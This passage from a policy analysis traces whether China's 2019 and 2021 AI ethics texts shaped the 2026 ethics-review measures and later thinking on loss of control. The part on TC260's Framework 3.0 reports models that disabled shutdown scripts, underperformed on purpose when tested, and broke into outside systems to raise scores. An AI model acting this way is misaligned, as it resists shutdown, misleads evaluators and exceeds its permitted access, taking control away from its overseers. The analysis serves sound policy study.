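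These omissions are weaker evidence than they look, because a clause on legal basis normally cites texts with legal or political rank, which an expert committee's norms lack. MIIT's explanation didn't have to follow that convention, but it also left out the Norms, tracing the background to the 2022 Opinions, the 2023 measures and a party meeting in July 2024. In *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), Wei Yiming, an industry and technology expert, likewise called the 2026 measures an extension of the country's science and technology ethics framework.

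The wording gives a different impression. The table compares the opening articles and main principles of four texts, using CSET's English translation of the 2025 draft.

| Wording | 2021 Norms | 2023 measures | 2025 draft | 2026 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, justice, harmony, safety (公平、公正、和谐、安全), in that order | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Promote human well-being (增进人类福祉) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
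| Ensure controllability and trustworthiness (确保可控可信) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protect privacy and security (保护隐私安全) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Strengthen accountability (强化责任担当) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Respect the right to life; reasonably control risks; stay open and transparent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2026 measures take all five of their general principles from the 2023 measures and add two more. Both additions match headings in the Norms character for character. The four values in the first article also appear in the same order in both texts, which is unlikely to be chance. The changes between the draft and the final version are also consistent with MIIT having consulted the Norms, because the final version drops accountability from the list of principles and adds privacy, and both are headings in the Norms.

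Another possible link is Article 3 of the 2023 measures, which requires researchers to comply with the law and with "science and technology ethics norms" (科技伦理规范). A lawyer could argue that this general phrase covers the 2021 Norms and gives them some indirect legal force. The corresponding article of the 2026 measures omits the phrase, but the 2023 measures still govern anything the newer text does not address.

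However, the shared phrases contribute very little to making the 2026 measures binding. The measures are binding because of their committees, deadlines, second reviews and penalties, and the Norms contain none of these. The procedure came from the 2023 measures and, before that, from medical research. If MIIT had never seen the Norms, companies would probably face much the same process today. Some of the vocabulary is also older than either ethics text. In a 2018 speech quoted by Sheehan, Xi said that China must ensure AI is safe, reliable and controllable, and officials have had good reason to repeat those words ever since.

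A common origin in MOST could also explain part of the resemblance. MOST was behind the Governance Committee, and it also drafted the science ethics guidelines, led the 2023 measures and helped to issue the 2026 ones. The same officials and advisers may have carried ideas from one project to the next without treating the Norms as a source. However, the closest matches are in the 2026 measures, which MIIT led, and there are few in the 2023 measures, which MOST led. This weakens the explanation, although the 2023 measures may have few matches only because they cover all of science and had less need for phrases about AI.

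The most likely explanation is that some language in the 2026 measures was borrowed directly from the ethics texts, though this would be a modest kind of influence. A list of the people who drafted the measures would be better evidence, especially if it included members of the Governance Committee, but no such list is known.

The 2026 measures give the Promotion Office no task and reduce the role of MOST, the ministry that houses it. MOST keeps overall guidance of ethics supervision in science and technology and helps decide which AI projects need a second review, but Article 29 makes MIIT responsible for AI ethics. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* describes the same division of labour. In 2023 Sheehan thought that MOST's profile might rise as regulators turned to the underlying technology, and that MIIT would gain as they turned to industrial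 uses; on ethics review, MIIT has gained more than MOST.

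## Whether the ethics texts shaped thinking about risks from advanced AI

Chinese researchers and officials now discuss severe risks from advanced AI, such as loss of human control, far more than they did when the State Council published the 2017 plan. Both ethics texts mention these risks, but there is little evidence that they caused the change. International contact and the work of a few well-connected people explain more of it.

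### Ding's account from 2018

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is a useful baseline. Ding worked from his own translations of Chinese texts, statistics on China's AI capabilities, and conversations with people who had consulted with Chinese companies and institutions. Most of the report concerns chips, data, research and investment, and only about a page deals with ethics and safety.

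Ding cites the Promotion Office as an example of ministries competing over AI policy. An earlier plan had made four agencies responsible for advancing the AI industry: MOST, the NDRC, MIIT and the CAC. The 2017 plan put the new office under MOST and, by Ding's account, named none of the other three. Ding expected the infighting to continue after the office opened. He doesn't mention the Advisory Committee in this passage, and he mentions neither the office nor the committee on his page about safety.

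On safety, he found that Chinese institutions had little contact with Western ones. Only one of the more than 150 people who attended the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, held in California, worked at a Chinese institution. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had funded 37 safety researchers, but none of the work took place at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed the institute's open letter against autonomous weapons, three were at Chinese institutions, all in Hong Kong. These numbers are a poor measure of interest within China, since they partly depend on whom the organisers knew and invited.

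Ding saw more promising signs inside China. In November 2017 Tencent's research institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's think tank, published a book that discussed the Asilomar conference's principles in detail. It called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At the launch seminar, the dean of Tsinghua's law school said that people should embrace AI rather than worry too much about it, while another legal expert wanted scholars to tackle the problems early. Ding thought it was too soon for firm conclusions about where the debate would lead.

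This exchange took place more than a year before MOST set up the Governance Committee, so Chinese discussion of how to control advanced AI did not begin with the committee. Ding's report also predates both ethics texts and can serve only as an early forecast. It has proved fairly accurate, because the discussion grew and the ministries still compete.

Ding has returned to the subject since, but is not known to have judged either text again. In April 2025, in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy* (2025), he spent about seven minutes on Chinese attitudes to AI safety and more than twice as long on how AI spreads through an economy. None of the topics listed for the interview concerns MOST or its committees. In his newsletter, *ChinAI #343* translates the main points of a report on AI safety by the think tank CAICT, and *ChinAI #351* covers CAICT's safety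 tests for 2026. Readers voted for the topic of the second issue, so it reflects their interests more than his.

### Two clauses and a claim about them

The last of the 2019 Principles, on agile governance, ends with a call to keep studying and anticipating the potential risks of "increasingly advanced AI". The 2021 Norms place less emphasis on anticipating risks and are firmer about control. Under Article 3's provision on controllability and trustworthiness, everyone involved with AI should "ensure that AI is always under human control".

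That clause is less dramatic when read with the words before it, which give people the right to decline an AI service and to leave an interaction with AI or stop an AI system at any time. These rights apply to a customer who wants to get away from a chatbot as much as to a laboratory whose model resists being switched off. The Governance Committee may have had both in mind, but it did not mention catastrophe.

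Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s, and that these concerns "first surfaced significantly in the policy ecosystem" with the Norms. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

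The 2019 clause is a problem for this claim because the same committee published it two years earlier and it refers more directly to future systems. Three weeks before that clause appeared, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and several partners had issued the Beijing AI Principles, which encouraged research on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence by name. The 2017 plan had referred to "robot alienation" even earlier, and it came from the State Council, a far more powerful body than the committee.

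The word "significantly" makes the Carnegie claim easier to defend. The 2019 clause calls for research, whereas the 2021 clause states how every AI system should be run, and one could reasonably count only the second as policy. But the Norms were voluntary too. Singer and colleagues also credit the Norms to MOST in their main text but to an advisory body of the ministry in their profile of Xue Lan. The profile is more accurate, and concern among advisers is weaker evidence of official thinking than concern at the ministry itself.

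Later policy is also evidence against a large effect. Singer and colleagues find that policymakers' immediate priority was still controlling content. For example, the safety assessments in the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI focused mainly on politically sensitive output. If the human-control clause had shaped regulators' priorities, its influence would likely have appeared in those assessments.

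Singer and colleagues date the wider change to around 2023, when Chinese scientists were publishing surveys of alignment, the work of keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. Chinese scientists also built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers cyberattacks, psychological manipulation and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Singer and colleagues don't trace any of this research to the Norms. The Norms look like an early sign of a concern that some experts already had and that later grew for other reasons.

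### From the Governance Committee to CnAISDA

The ethics texts could also have had influence through people. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris, presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The British and American institutes are government bodies whose work includes testing advanced models. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, BAAI and research groups within MIIT, and mainly represents China abroad.

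Xue Lan and Zeng Yi of the Governance Committee helped to build it. Xue had signed two of the three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western experts warned of existential risks. He also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he raised the possibility of extinction with the UN Security Council. He directs an AI safety institute in Beijing that appears to test Chinese models.

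A third link is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another founding member of the Governance Committee. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the same three Carnegie authors, names him as one of seven leading figures in CnAISDA. Three of the committee's seven founding members therefore went on to prominent roles in CnAISDA.

MOST had given these three an official role in AI governance well before international summits took up frontier risks, and this may have helped them reach officials later. Singer and colleagues cite a Chinese article from March 2025 that still describes Zeng as a member of the committee.

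But the committee does not seem to have been necessary. Two of CnAISDA's most prominent figures, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, were not among the committee's founding members. Yao, a Turing Award winner, is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues. Fu led work in 2019 on a separate set of AI principles, which also included the idea of safe and controllable AI. Xue sat on the Advisory Committee before the Governance Committee existed. He and Zeng would probably have been invited to the same meetings anyway.

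Singer and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, put much more weight on events abroad. In November 2023 the British government invited China to a summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes. They say this gave leading Chinese experts a model for an institute of their own and a reason to want one, since it would let them join international discussions. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists warmed to the idea after comments from Max Tegmark, a prominent US-based AI researcher. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to be competing to become China's institute.

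This account is persuasive on timing. Xue's and Zeng's best-known warnings came in 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT and a burst of international activity, rather than in the years just after the Norms. The account also fits Ding's 2018 count, which found hardly any Chinese experts in Western safety initiatives. By 2025, Zeng was on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report. This kind of contact changed most. The committee may have helped select people who were ready for it, but the statements are in individuals' names, and there is no known statement on extreme risks from the committee itself.

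Even these individuals have limited influence. When the three Carnegie authors wrote for AI Frontiers in 2025, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An NDRC official had confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA, but the authors thought it had taken little substantive action on global-scale risks. Its members had done more; the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, had tested Chinese and foreign models for dangerous capabilities and published the results.

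### Concordia AI's surveys

The Shanghai laboratory worked on those tests with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that also publishes the most regular surveys of the field. Its *State of AI Safety in China* reports came out in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. Xue and Zhou both spoke at its safety forum in Shanghai in 2026, according to the archive of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI therefore takes part in the field it surveys, knows the people it writes about, and has an interest in showing that their field is growing.

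The May 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), runs to 107 slides. Its executive summary opens with technical research, which it describes as much better and more relevant to advanced AI than before. Chinese groups had published nearly 15 papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months, and 11 groups had written a substantial portion of them. The summary then covers diplomacy, including the Bletchley summit's declaration, a joint statement with France and plans for talks between governments. In these opening findings, Concordia AI credits laboratories and diplomats, not MOST or its ethics texts. The summary may omit much of what the slides cover, so this shows only what Concordia AI thought most worth knowing.

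The newsletter's headlines from May to October 2026 have a similar emphasis. They cover the CAC's warnings about loss of control and biological risks, a new framework from a standards body, talks with the United States and the World AI Conference in Shanghai. None mentions MOST, the Governance Committee or either ethics text. But headlines reflect current news, so a five-year-old text would rarely appear in one.

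### Where frontier risk is handled in 2026

The standards body is TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. It published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 drafted the framework under the CAC's guidance. The article names two research and technical bodies that took part, one of them the CAC's data and technology centre, but does not mention MOST.

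The framework is voluntary, but it may matter more than the Norms did. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow in managing the risks of AI products. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the previous version could foreshadow technical standards and possibly regulations.

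TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also treats advanced AI in far more detail than the Governance Committee ever did. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour describes models that changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 is therefore addressing systems that may not obey an order to stop, while the Norms simply gave people the right to stop an AI system at any time. The framework also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and calls for research on shared rules for catastrophic risks. It still describes innovation as the first priority.

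Other official work gives loss of control less prominence. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, TC260's report on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. Another issue of the newsletter, *AI Safety in China #24*, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

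Political control also remains central. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major AI risks in the CAC's journal in September 2026, beginning with threats to political, institutional and ideological security. A year earlier, China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) had warned foreign readers not to let hopes of a shared agenda on catastrophic risks hide the party's political aims. That warning still applies, since the CAC oversees work on both catastrophic risks and political control.

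The newer documents show little sign of building on the ethics texts. In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 names only its own 2024 and 2025 versions as the basis. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, likewise refers to CAICT's earlier publications. Neither preface mentions the Governance Committee.

TC260's fifth principle, on preventing loss of control, ends with 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI is always under human control"), which is identical to the clause in the Norms. Its second principle includes "agile governance" (敏捷治理), the heading of the last of the 2019 Principles. But both phrases are also in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal that China launched in October 2023. Xinhua presents the series of frameworks as a way of carrying out that initiative, which makes it the more likely immediate source. The diplomats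 may have got the words from the Governance Committee, but by 2023 the phrases were common enough in Chinese policy to have come from elsewhere.
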